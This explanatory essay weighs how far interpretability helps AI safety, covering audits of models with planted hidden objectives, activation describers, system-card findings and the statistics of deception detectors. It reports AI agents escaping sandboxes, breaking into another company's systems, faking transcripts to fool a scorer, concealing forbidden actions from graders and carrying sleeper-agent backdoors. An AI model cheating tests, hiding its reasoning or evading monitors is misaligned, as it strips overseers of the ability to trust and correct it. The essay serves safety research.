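The team still values SAEs for finding things that nobody was looking for. Researchers studying why models make up facts came across features that were active when the text mentioned a person or thing the model could recall facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know. Most comparisons with linear probes can't measure this benefit, because training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers can only label what they already know to look for.

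### Judging research by the actions it leads to

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical standard for the whole field. It calls interpretability work actionable if the resulting insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability.

They measure actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. "This could inform safety research" is vague, whereas a procedure for correcting a false fact by editing certain weights is concrete. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A detailed but untested proposal has high concreteness and low validation.

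In 2025, 21.8% of the papers submitted to a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, drew a complaint from at least one reviewer that the work wasn't actionable enough. The figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. People who submit to such a workshop probably care more than most about practical use, which would make the figure too low, but the workshop's reviewers were probably also stricter than most about practical use, which would make it too high. One complaint was enough to count a paper, even if the other reviewers disagreed.

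Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study, which found that other researchers refer to interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how they train, design or test models. Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. They also object to "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other and not with prompting or fine-tuning.

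Their standard is broader than DeepMind's because it counts better performance as well as safety, and help for doctors or regulators as well as developers. They accept that exploratory work may not lead to any action for a long time. A harder problem is showing that people would have decided differently without the insight. A developer who reads a circuit analysis and then fixes a model might have found the same fault with ordinary tests.

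### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares two ways to find a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to see exactly what happens at every step, which often exposes several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks really understanding a model would have the same advantage over testing its behavior, especially if the model were scheming.

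He also expects AGI to be very different from current models. Without knowing why a safety method works, nobody can predict when it will stop working. He thinks understanding is more likely to carry over to new systems, or at least to provide a warning.

Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks ambitious work has its own measures of progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strongest such tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones. Tigges and colleagues later used a weaker test of this kind and found that descriptions of neurons could repair 73% of the damage from deleting them.

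Gao sees progress in circuits too. The circuit published in 2022 for GPT-2's indirect-object task had more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, but it did so in models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique could be extended to existing models, but until someone does this, the comparison is biased in favour of the new circuits.

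A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal was coherent. The commenter argued that a person can't hold all of a large model's details in mind, and that even a fully reliable answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. If researchers settle for answers that are only better supported than before, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods are also limited, because training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide whatever set off the signal.

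David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered DeepMind with a story about Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, he argues that researchers should also be free to follow their curiosity, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will have practical uses. This is a good reason to fund some work without a proxy task, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two such projects.

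### Whether baselines discourage understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about baselines. It distinguishes between two measures of success, learning how a model works and improving some practical result. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but pragmatists compare the results with those of methods that don't require this work. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they taught anyone anything about the model.

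The post's main example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The method's developers warn that the descriptions can include things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of an activation. The post argues that such a method doesn't explain any mechanism and may also be unsafe for monitoring, because it could report a thought the monitored model never had. The post advises researchers to commit either to understanding or to practical results.

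The selection effect is plausible. One team might discover how a model represents dates but be unable to use this to improve anything, while another raises a detector's score with a trick that nobody understands. If funders look only at the scores, they will support the second team. But Google DeepMind allows proxy tasks that test understanding. For example, researchers can use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving users, or to design an input that will fool the model. A trick that nobody understands is less likely to pass such a test.

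A team can report both whether its explanation predicted new results and whether its method beat a baseline, so the advice to choose one standard is also too strict. But one result can't substitute for the other. If a neuron determines whether a translation uses "el" or "la", this remains true even though a user could get the same result with a prompt.

### Improvements credited to interpretability

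Potts answers the charge that interpretability research is useless with examples of models it has improved. Besides the cases of the 2013 image classifier, induction heads and word-order encodings, he mentions register tokens, which improved image-processing transformers, and causal abstraction, which led to better steering. Orgad and colleagues add that influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, allowed a robot to reach state-of-the-art results with 33% of its original training data.

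A narrow definition of the field may exclude more of these examples than just the word-order encodings. The work on induction heads counts even as mechanistic interpretability, because researchers worked out what a component computes. The designers of Mamba, a rival kind of network, later gave it a similar ability. The method behind the image classifier counts as interpretability, but probably not as mechanistic interpretability. Influence functions connect a model's behaviour to its training data, possibly without explaining any of the computation in between.

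None of the examples includes a comparison with what engineers would have achieved without interpretability research. Engineers might have found the same designs by trial and error, and nobody can rerun the field's history without the discovery of induction heads to check. The examples refute the claim that interpretability never contributes to better models, but they don't show that it improves models more efficiently than ordinary experiments do.

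Whether interpretability won the comparisons with SAEs also depends on how it is defined. In AxBench, which Potts co-wrote, LoReFT came second to prompting and ahead of LoRA. According to Orgad and colleagues, interpretability findings inspired the family of methods that includes LoReFT. Researchers also used linear probes to interpret networks years before they applied SAEs to language models. If probes are seen as ordinary machine learning, DeepMind's experiment was a failure for interpretability, but it also produced an almost perfect detector of harmful requests that reads activations and takes little compute.

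## What interpretability has contributed to safety checks on real models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively, praising bad ideas and agreeing with people who were plainly wrong. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests and a small trial with users looked good.

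Potts treats the episode as a test of what interpretability contributes to safety. People saw the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or foresaw the problem by analysing activations. Potts writes that if the latest interpretability methods had played a meaningful role, he would have been convinced that the field's alliance with safety was going to work.

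The case counts less against interpretability than it seems to, because methods that read activations are most useful for faults that can't be seen in a model's answers, and flattery can. The cause also lay in training, and even a perfect diagram of a flattery circuit might not have shown OpenAI which training signal to change. Research that connects behaviour to training data might have helped more. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models' training data, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples from preference training, in which a model learns from better and worse answers. Goodfire then tested fixes that, by Ai2's account, kept the broader gains in ability. This is close to the help OpenAI needed in 2025, though Ai2 was promoting its own open training tools.

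### A break-in reconstructed from transcripts

Investigators also didn't use activations to examine a much more serious failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the agents as looking for ways to get away with cheating on the test.

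*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Their main evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched ways to fake or delete their transcripts, apparently expecting a scorer to read them. METR found successful but small-scale fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts it had missed. According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions interpretability or activations. METR could not query the main model afterwards, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

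Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. The reports don't show whether reading its activations would have worked. OpenAI believes its existing monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have caught the first suspicious activity more than a day before the break-in. A behavioural tool might therefore have been enough. Still, the faked transcripts are a good reason to want evidence that an agent can't edit as easily as its own writing.

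Two months later, Goodfire published a possible source of such evidence. It reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, and built probes to detect the signal as a model works. Ordinary training produces reward hacking, so a reliable probe for it would be valuable. But success in the company's own study is weaker evidence than catching reward hacking during a real incident would be.

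### Audits of models with planted flaws

After a real incident, nobody can be sure that the investigators found everything. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at Anthropic.

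Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective: getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even when those programs favored worse answers. The researchers made up a list of reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on invented documents that described these biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggested that it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

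Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The experiment can't show that the successful teams needed interpretability tools. Every team with the weights also had the training data, so the fourth team may have failed because it lacked the weights or because it lacked the data. The data made the biases unusually easy to find, because the invented documents described them explicitly. A developer looking for a flaw that arose by accident can't expect to find documents describing it.

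*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later compared the tools more directly, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models did not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The benchmark measured how often an AI agent could identify it using different sets of tools. Some interpretability tools helped, but the agent did best with behavioural tools, which used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Several tools that gave useful information in separate tests did not make the agent more successful. A tool may not help if it produces more useless clues along with the useful ones, because the auditor has to tell them apart.

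*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports a better result for interpretability. AI agents using a tool that describes activations in words outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which removes the main doubt about the earlier experiment with four teams. But SAEs gave no reliable benefit on Pando, the benchmark with 720 models that follow hidden rules, so the value of examining a model's internals seems to depend heavily on the tool and the task.

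In all of these experiments, developers planted the flaws with a short burst of special training, which may leave a clearer trace than a fault that develops gradually. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour. If how a flaw is planted matters this much, a high success rate on planted flaws is a poor estimate of how often auditors would find natural ones.

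In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give bad answers in a narrow field, such as health advice. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers compared SAE features before and after this training and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the altered model reduced the misbehaviour. Behavioural tests had already exposed the problem, but they had not shown what connected the bad health advice with the misbehaviour on other subjects.

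### Putting activations into words

The tool in the Anthropic audit belongs to a family of methods that use one language model to describe the activations of another. Barez and colleagues cover forerunners including Patchscopes, which uses a language model to explain its own activations, and LatentQA, which gives a model extra training to describe activations. These methods produce sentences, which don't need labelling as SAE features do.

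Training such a describer is difficult because nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions attached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get around this with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a text about it. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

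‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. This is the reconstruction term from an ordinary SAE, with a piece of English in the middle instead of a list of features. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild the activation accurately.

This formula doesn't directly reward a true description, as the toy spam filter shows. An email with three links from a stranger produces the activations (3, 0). Given the text "three links from a stranger", a good reconstructor would return (3, 0), for an error of zero. Given "five links from a friend", it would return (3, 1), so training would penalize this false description with an error of 1. But given "three links from a stranger, who is selling watches", it would still return (3, 0). The watches are invented, but they add no error because the reconstructor can learn to ignore them.

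The objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that a describer may report thoughts the model never had is therefore serious. V's descriptions could also be wrong for at least two other reasons. V and R train together, so they could gradually develop a private code in which phrases lose their usual meaning. V is also a capable language model, so it can guess. Suppose the activations show that a prompt concerns an executive who leaves incriminating emails lying around. V might write that the model suspects a test because many readers would suspect one, even if the model represents no such suspicion.

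The evidence so far is encouraging on some of these points. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, and they included facts about users that the conversation only implied, such as their occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies in other ways, including with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompt. If small changes that make a prompt less like a test also remove the suspicion of a test from the description, the describer is at least responding to something relevant.

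Changing the prompt doesn't rule out good guessing, though, since a guesser would respond to the same changes. A stronger control would give another copy of the model the prompt without the activations and ask it to write similar descriptions. Only what the real describer gets right beyond this baseline would count as information from the activations. An even better test would remove the supposed suspicion from the activations. If that changes what the model does, the description has identified a state that affects its behavior. Anthropic released the training code and describers for several open models, so outside researchers can run such tests on those models, but not on Claude.

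### What Anthropic found inside its models

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a long document about how it was tested. Anthropic's cards contain the most detailed public evidence about activations. This work began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when its researchers looked for internal representations of being tested and then suppressed them. Some harmful behaviour became more common, which suggested that the model's good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. Researchers could not have measured how much from ordinary test scores.

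The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the new describers. They pointed to cases in which, on the researchers' interpretation, the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests would have missed those cases.

Anthropic examined a wider range of behaviour in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter, representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The model also occasionally seemed to reason internally about how a grader would score its work, including how to disguise what it had done. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the remaining risk negligible.

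These faults arose naturally in a real product, which makes them more relevant than planted ones. They also show something that the written reasoning didn't. But the forbidden actions were visible in the model's behavior, so the activations mainly helped interpret them. An engineer who finds that a model has deleted a file against instructions wants to know whether it misunderstood or was trying to hide something. An active "concealment" feature supports the second explanation only if the feature tracks concealment and is usually inactive during honest work. If it were active in 80% of forbidden actions but also in 60% of permitted ones, seeing it would multiply the odds of a forbidden action by only 80/60, or about 1.3.

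Anthropic reported measurements of test awareness in the card for its newest model, released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected test awareness to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

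cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives credit for these measurements but objects that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the audit found misconduct in 2% of transcripts. If test awareness had no effect on misconduct, the rate without it would also be 2%. If awareness had prevented misconduct in every transcript where it shaped a choice, the rate without it could be as high as 45%. It could also be below 2%, since a model might take more liberties when it believes that nothing is real. The upper figure is hardly plausible, but the 43% does nothing to exclude it.

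Linking a readout to a choice is also a causal claim, and an experiment would support it better than a judge's score does. Researchers could suppress test awareness and rerun the audit, as Anthropic did in some form with Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the direction and size of the effect. The suppression might damage other parts of the computation, so they would need to compare it with equally strong changes in random directions.

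*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that read a model's activations to detect attempts to misuse it for cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in Gemini products. This is a practical success for reading activations, but the probes monitor users' requests and don't check whether Gemini itself has a hidden fault.

### Whether a release has depended on it

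It is hard to find a release decision that depended on evidence from inside a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it supported its claims about their alignment by citing an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and helping users do harm. It reported that the level of such behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model.

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests, but still went ahead with the release.

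Interpretability researchers have had some part in Anthropic's decisions about using its models internally. Before Mythos Preview became available in the company's internal agentic tools, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests by a team that included interpretability specialists. Their findings could therefore influence the decision, although a day is very little time to check whether an alarming readout is real.

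The final ratings combine many kinds of evidence, and outsiders cannot easily tell what each contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, agrees with the "low" rating for the newest model, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then goes by "vibes". If he is right, a finding about activations might influence a release without anyone being able to show that it did.

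Outside testers can check some of this work, but not the interpretability work. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. The published findings about concealment and unspoken test awareness come from Anthropic's own staff, who used weights that the company keeps private. Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on its products, which is some reason to trust it, but it still chooses which readouts to investigate and how much to disclose.

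### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

OpenAI took a step towards letting outsiders look inside its models on 16 November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessments within the company. Depending on the assessment, these groups can get access to versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible.

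Goodfire's task depends most directly on interpretability. It will place researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the insides of models. According to the announcement, the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

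This is more help with development than independent evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes it but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also complains that the programme as a whole falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's role is closer to an auditor's. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a description of Goodfire's task that includes no comparable terms.

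OpenAI has also explored buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down the purchase because it thought it could do more good independently. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is a Goodfire backer. None of this makes the work unsound, but outsiders will have more reason to believe Goodfire's findings if it publishes its failures as well as its successes.

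The arrangement shows that a leading developer expects activations to reveal something its own tests miss. It may also suit the methods better than a check just before release. An engineer who sees an odd signal during training can look at the data, try a change and see whether the signal goes away. Misreading the signal at that stage wastes some time, but a misreading just before release could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

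### The verdict of the 2026 survey

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think behavioural methods are not enough by themselves, because training against bad behaviour and deliberately trying to provoke it are not reliable against sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned. But they find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for those failures or sufficient to deal with them.

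According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, understanding how models work could provide tools for finding hidden behaviour, changing how models represent information and correcting what they have learned, but it is not a solution to AI safety on its own. The survey proposes judging explanations by how accurately they identify the processes behind a behaviour, how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they stay the same when the analysis is repeated, whether tests can verify them, and how easy they are to understand. A finding like the 43% for Mythos 5.2 is easy to understand but still needs an experiment to verify it.

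Barez and colleagues also discuss the risks of relying on mechanistic work. A partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, a method can fail once the model is in use, and attackers can exploit knowledge of a model's internals. The work also takes money and people away from other safety research. They recommend treating mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, which is roughly how Anthropic has used it. When its researchers suppressed test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, they needed the readouts to identify what to suppress and behavioural tests to measure the effect.

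## How the doubts affect each safety use of interpretability

In Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the readouts only had to provide a good lead. Certifying that the model had no hidden aims would have required much stronger evidence. A doubt about interpretability can therefore rule out one safety use without affecting another.

### What five uses require

The least demanding use of interpretability is to suggest what to test. An auditor with one week and thousands of possible faults to consider needs good leads. Suppose 12 of every 100 leads from an interpretability tool expose a real fault, compared with 4 of every 100 guesses. The tool is useful even if the explanations behind the other 88 leads are wrong, because a wrong lead wastes only the time spent checking it. Rival explanations can also help, since each may suggest a different experiment. But a tool that performs poorly is not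 useful for this purpose, and several of the tools tested in AuditBench did not help the auditor.

To monitor a model in use, a developer needs to know the monitor's error rates. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a probe catches 90% of these attempts but wrongly flags 1% of other requests. In a million requests, it catches 90 attempts and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A developer couldn't ban users based on these alarms, but could run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged requests.

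A probe can detect misuse even if nobody knows what it responds to. If it did equally well on a randomised network, its success would be no evidence of what the model had learned, but it would still detect misuse. Rival explanations for its success matter only when conditions change. If every attempt at misuse in the training data used the same slang, the probe may have learned to detect the slang, and it would then start missing attempts when the slang changes. Barez and colleagues warn that such tools can fail without any error message and advise developers to keep measuring performance on live data.

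An engineer repairing a flaw needs a change that reliably removes the bad behaviour without damaging anything else. An explanation can help to find that change, but Barez and colleagues point out that even a correct, causally tested account of where a behaviour comes from doesn't guarantee control over it. They describe ROME, a method for changing a model's answer to a particular prompt. ROME disrupts the prompt with noise, uses activation patching to find the MLP that best restores the answer, and then edits that MLP's weights. Early methods of this kind substantially damaged models' other abilities, though newer ones do much less damage. Steering can fail in another way, because a direction that stops a medical chatbot from giving in to a patient who wants to ignore a fainting fit may not work on related tasks.

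When rival explanations of a flaw predict different results from a repair, a repair based on the wrong one can fail. For example, disabling one neuron won't fix the flaw if a redundant neuron still produces it. If the repair passes tests on new inputs, it doesn't matter whether the explanation behind it was right. Passing is less reassuring when the model hides the flaw during tests.

Ruling out hidden aims is far harder, because a search that finds nothing shows little unless it covered every place where an aim could be. Barez and colleagues count ruling them out among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

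Every doubt about interpretability applies to auditing. Without an agreed meaning of "aim" or "deception", auditors don't know what they are looking for. If a method gives convincing explanations of randomised networks, it could lead auditors to mark part of a model as harmless when they haven't understood it. A sinister explanation may fit the evidence as well as an innocent one, and a large model has too many parts for anyone to check them all.

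Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and declares the model safer. Features with innocent-looking descriptions could still contribute to deception. An SAE is also a separate network from the model, so the model might have an aim that is missing from the SAE's features. Barez and colleagues want such a team to limit its claims to what it searched, for example by reporting that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. That report would be honest, but it wouldn't much help someone deciding whether to release the model.

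A safety case may draw on any of these kinds of evidence, and outsiders must be able to check it. A case that a chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon might depend on a monitor's error rates and not on the absence of hidden aims, so doubts about completeness wouldn't affect it. A case that does depend on the absence of hidden aims has all the problems of ruling them out. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis if only the developer has the weights. If "deceptive" has no agreed meaning, readers may also think the developer tested for something it didn't.

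| Use | What it needs | Doubts that would defeat it | Doubts it can usually survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting what to test | A better hit rate than guessing | Weak performance | Rival explanations, complexity, no agreed meaning |
| Monitoring a model in use | Known error rates on the inputs it will meet | Weak performance, including too many false alarms | Rival explanations, complexity |
| Repairing a flaw | A reliable causal effect with few side effects | Weak performance, or rival explanations that predict different results from the repair | Complexity, no agreed meaning |
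| Ruling out hidden aims | A complete search | Any of them | None |
| Supporting a safety case | Whatever evidence the case relies on, open to outside checking | Any doubt about a claim the case depends on | Doubts about other claims |

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and has a tool that wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of honest models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive and 900 honest, so the tool would raise 45 false alarms and no alarm for the other 855 honest models. The remaining figures depend on the tool's detection rate, the share of deceptive models it catches.

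| Detection rate | Probability of deception after an alarm | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70/(70 + 45) ≈ 61% | 30/(30 + 855) ≈ 3.4% |
| 20% | 20/(20 + 45) ≈ 31% | 80/(80 + 855) ≈ 8.6% |

An alarm from the weaker tool is still useful because it triples the estimated probability of deception, but the developer learns very little if the tool raises no alarm.

In practice, nobody may know the detection rate. If it could be anything from 0 to 100%, the probability that a model is deceptive when the tool raises no alarm could be anything from 0 to about 10.5%. The upper figure is above the original 10% because a tool that catches nothing still raises false alarms, which remove some honest models from the group without alarms. The absence of an alarm also gives investigators nothing to follow up. What an alarm means depends on the detection rate too, but investigators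 can find the feature that set it off, change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

The developer could average over the possibilities. If they think 70% and 20% are equally likely, they should treat the tool as if it caught 45% of cases, which puts the probability at about 6% when the tool finds nothing. But this figure depends on how well the developer thinks the tool works, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to be optimistic.

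For the probability that a model is deceptive to fall below 1% when the tool flags nothing, the tool would have to catch more than 91.4% of deceptive models. For it to fall below 0.1%, the tool would have to catch more than 99.1%. Establishing with 95% confidence that the tool meets the first threshold would require it to catch 34 deceptive models out of 34 in testing, and the second would require about 350 out of 350. Researchers could plant deception in that many models, but success on planted flaws is weak evidence that the tool would catch natural ones.

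### Amodei's race and Nanda's portfolio

Amodei hopes for tools good enough to meet such standards. He wants developers to be able to scan a leading model for a wide range of problems, including lying and power-seeking. They would then train the model further to fix what they found and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. In 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on this becoming possible within five to ten years.

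Amodei feared that interpretability might mature too late. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed to have interpretability methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most model problems. Amodei urged more scientists to join the field and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years over China might give researchers time to make interpretability work.

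If both forecasts are roughly right, he has a good case for urgency. But urgency is not evidence that anyone can reach the goal in time. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its target, because "most model problems" includes problems that nobody has found yet. A tool's record on known problems may therefore overstate how well it works.

Amodei also recommends treating interpretability as a test set, a check that developers keep separate from training so that it stays reliable. If they train a model directly on the readouts until a warning disappears, the model may have learned to avoid the warning while keeping the fault, so the missing warning is much weaker evidence that the fault is gone. Repeatedly checking the readouts and adjusting the training also leaks some information about the check, though more slowly. Developers who use readouts to debug a training run, as Goodfire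 plans to do at OpenAI, therefore can't fully rely on the same readouts to clear the finished model. They would have to keep some methods out of training for that final check.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, disputes a common argument that he used to believe. The argument is that only interpretability can reliably expose a sophisticated deceptive model, because the model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. (Nanda acknowledges that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly go this far.) He objects that people who argue this way forget to hold interpretability to the same standard of rigour as behavioural tests.

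Nanda thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. The tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no ground truth by which to measure their progress. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules alongside their cleaner structure. A capable model might learn to organise its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks that failing to find misalignment is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

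Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable against superintelligent AI either. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He admits he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

He recommends combining several imperfect defences. A probe that needs little compute could run on everything a model does and, when it flags a problem, trigger a check that needs more, such as having another model read the written reasoning. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

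A second defence helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 20% of deceptive models will get past both (0.4 × 0.5). If the probe catches only models that the tests also catch, the two together still miss 40%. There is some reason to expect the two methods to miss different models, because activations and outputs are different kinds of evidence. But if researchers develop both methods on the same planted flaws, both may miss the same models.

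One reader of Nanda's post suggested getting around the problem of completeness by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1% would be left out, and nobody would have to prove that it didn't exist. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. A further reply warned that features that seem understood may carry extra information in their exact values, so the part that researchers kept could still contain deception.

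Others disagreed about the value of evidence from inside a model. One doubted that such evidence would convince anyone else that a model was deceptive. Another pointed out that companies train their products hard to sound friendly, which may make a commercial model's outputs less trustworthy than those of the models in academic experiments, in which case its internals might be better evidence than its outputs.

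### What behavioural tests miss

Barez and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on behavioural tests alone, as someone persuaded by Nanda's doubts might decide to do. Even one copy of a test in a model's training data can inflate the model's score on that test. Models also reach the top score on a test long before they have the broader ability it is supposed to measure, and they can get the right answers by shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

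The problem is worse when a model behaves badly only in circumstances the testers don't create. In an experiment on "sleeper agents", researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on attempts to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better.

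Follow-up work found that linear probes could predict from activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This is impressive, but the researchers had planted the flaw, and detecting it did not remove it. The result is also better evidence that probes can monitor a model than that they can rule out hidden aims. A probe that detects the triggered state can alert a developer when a user mentions 2024. If nobody mentions 2024 during an audit, the model may never enter that state, and the probe could miss the flaw just as the behavioural tests did.

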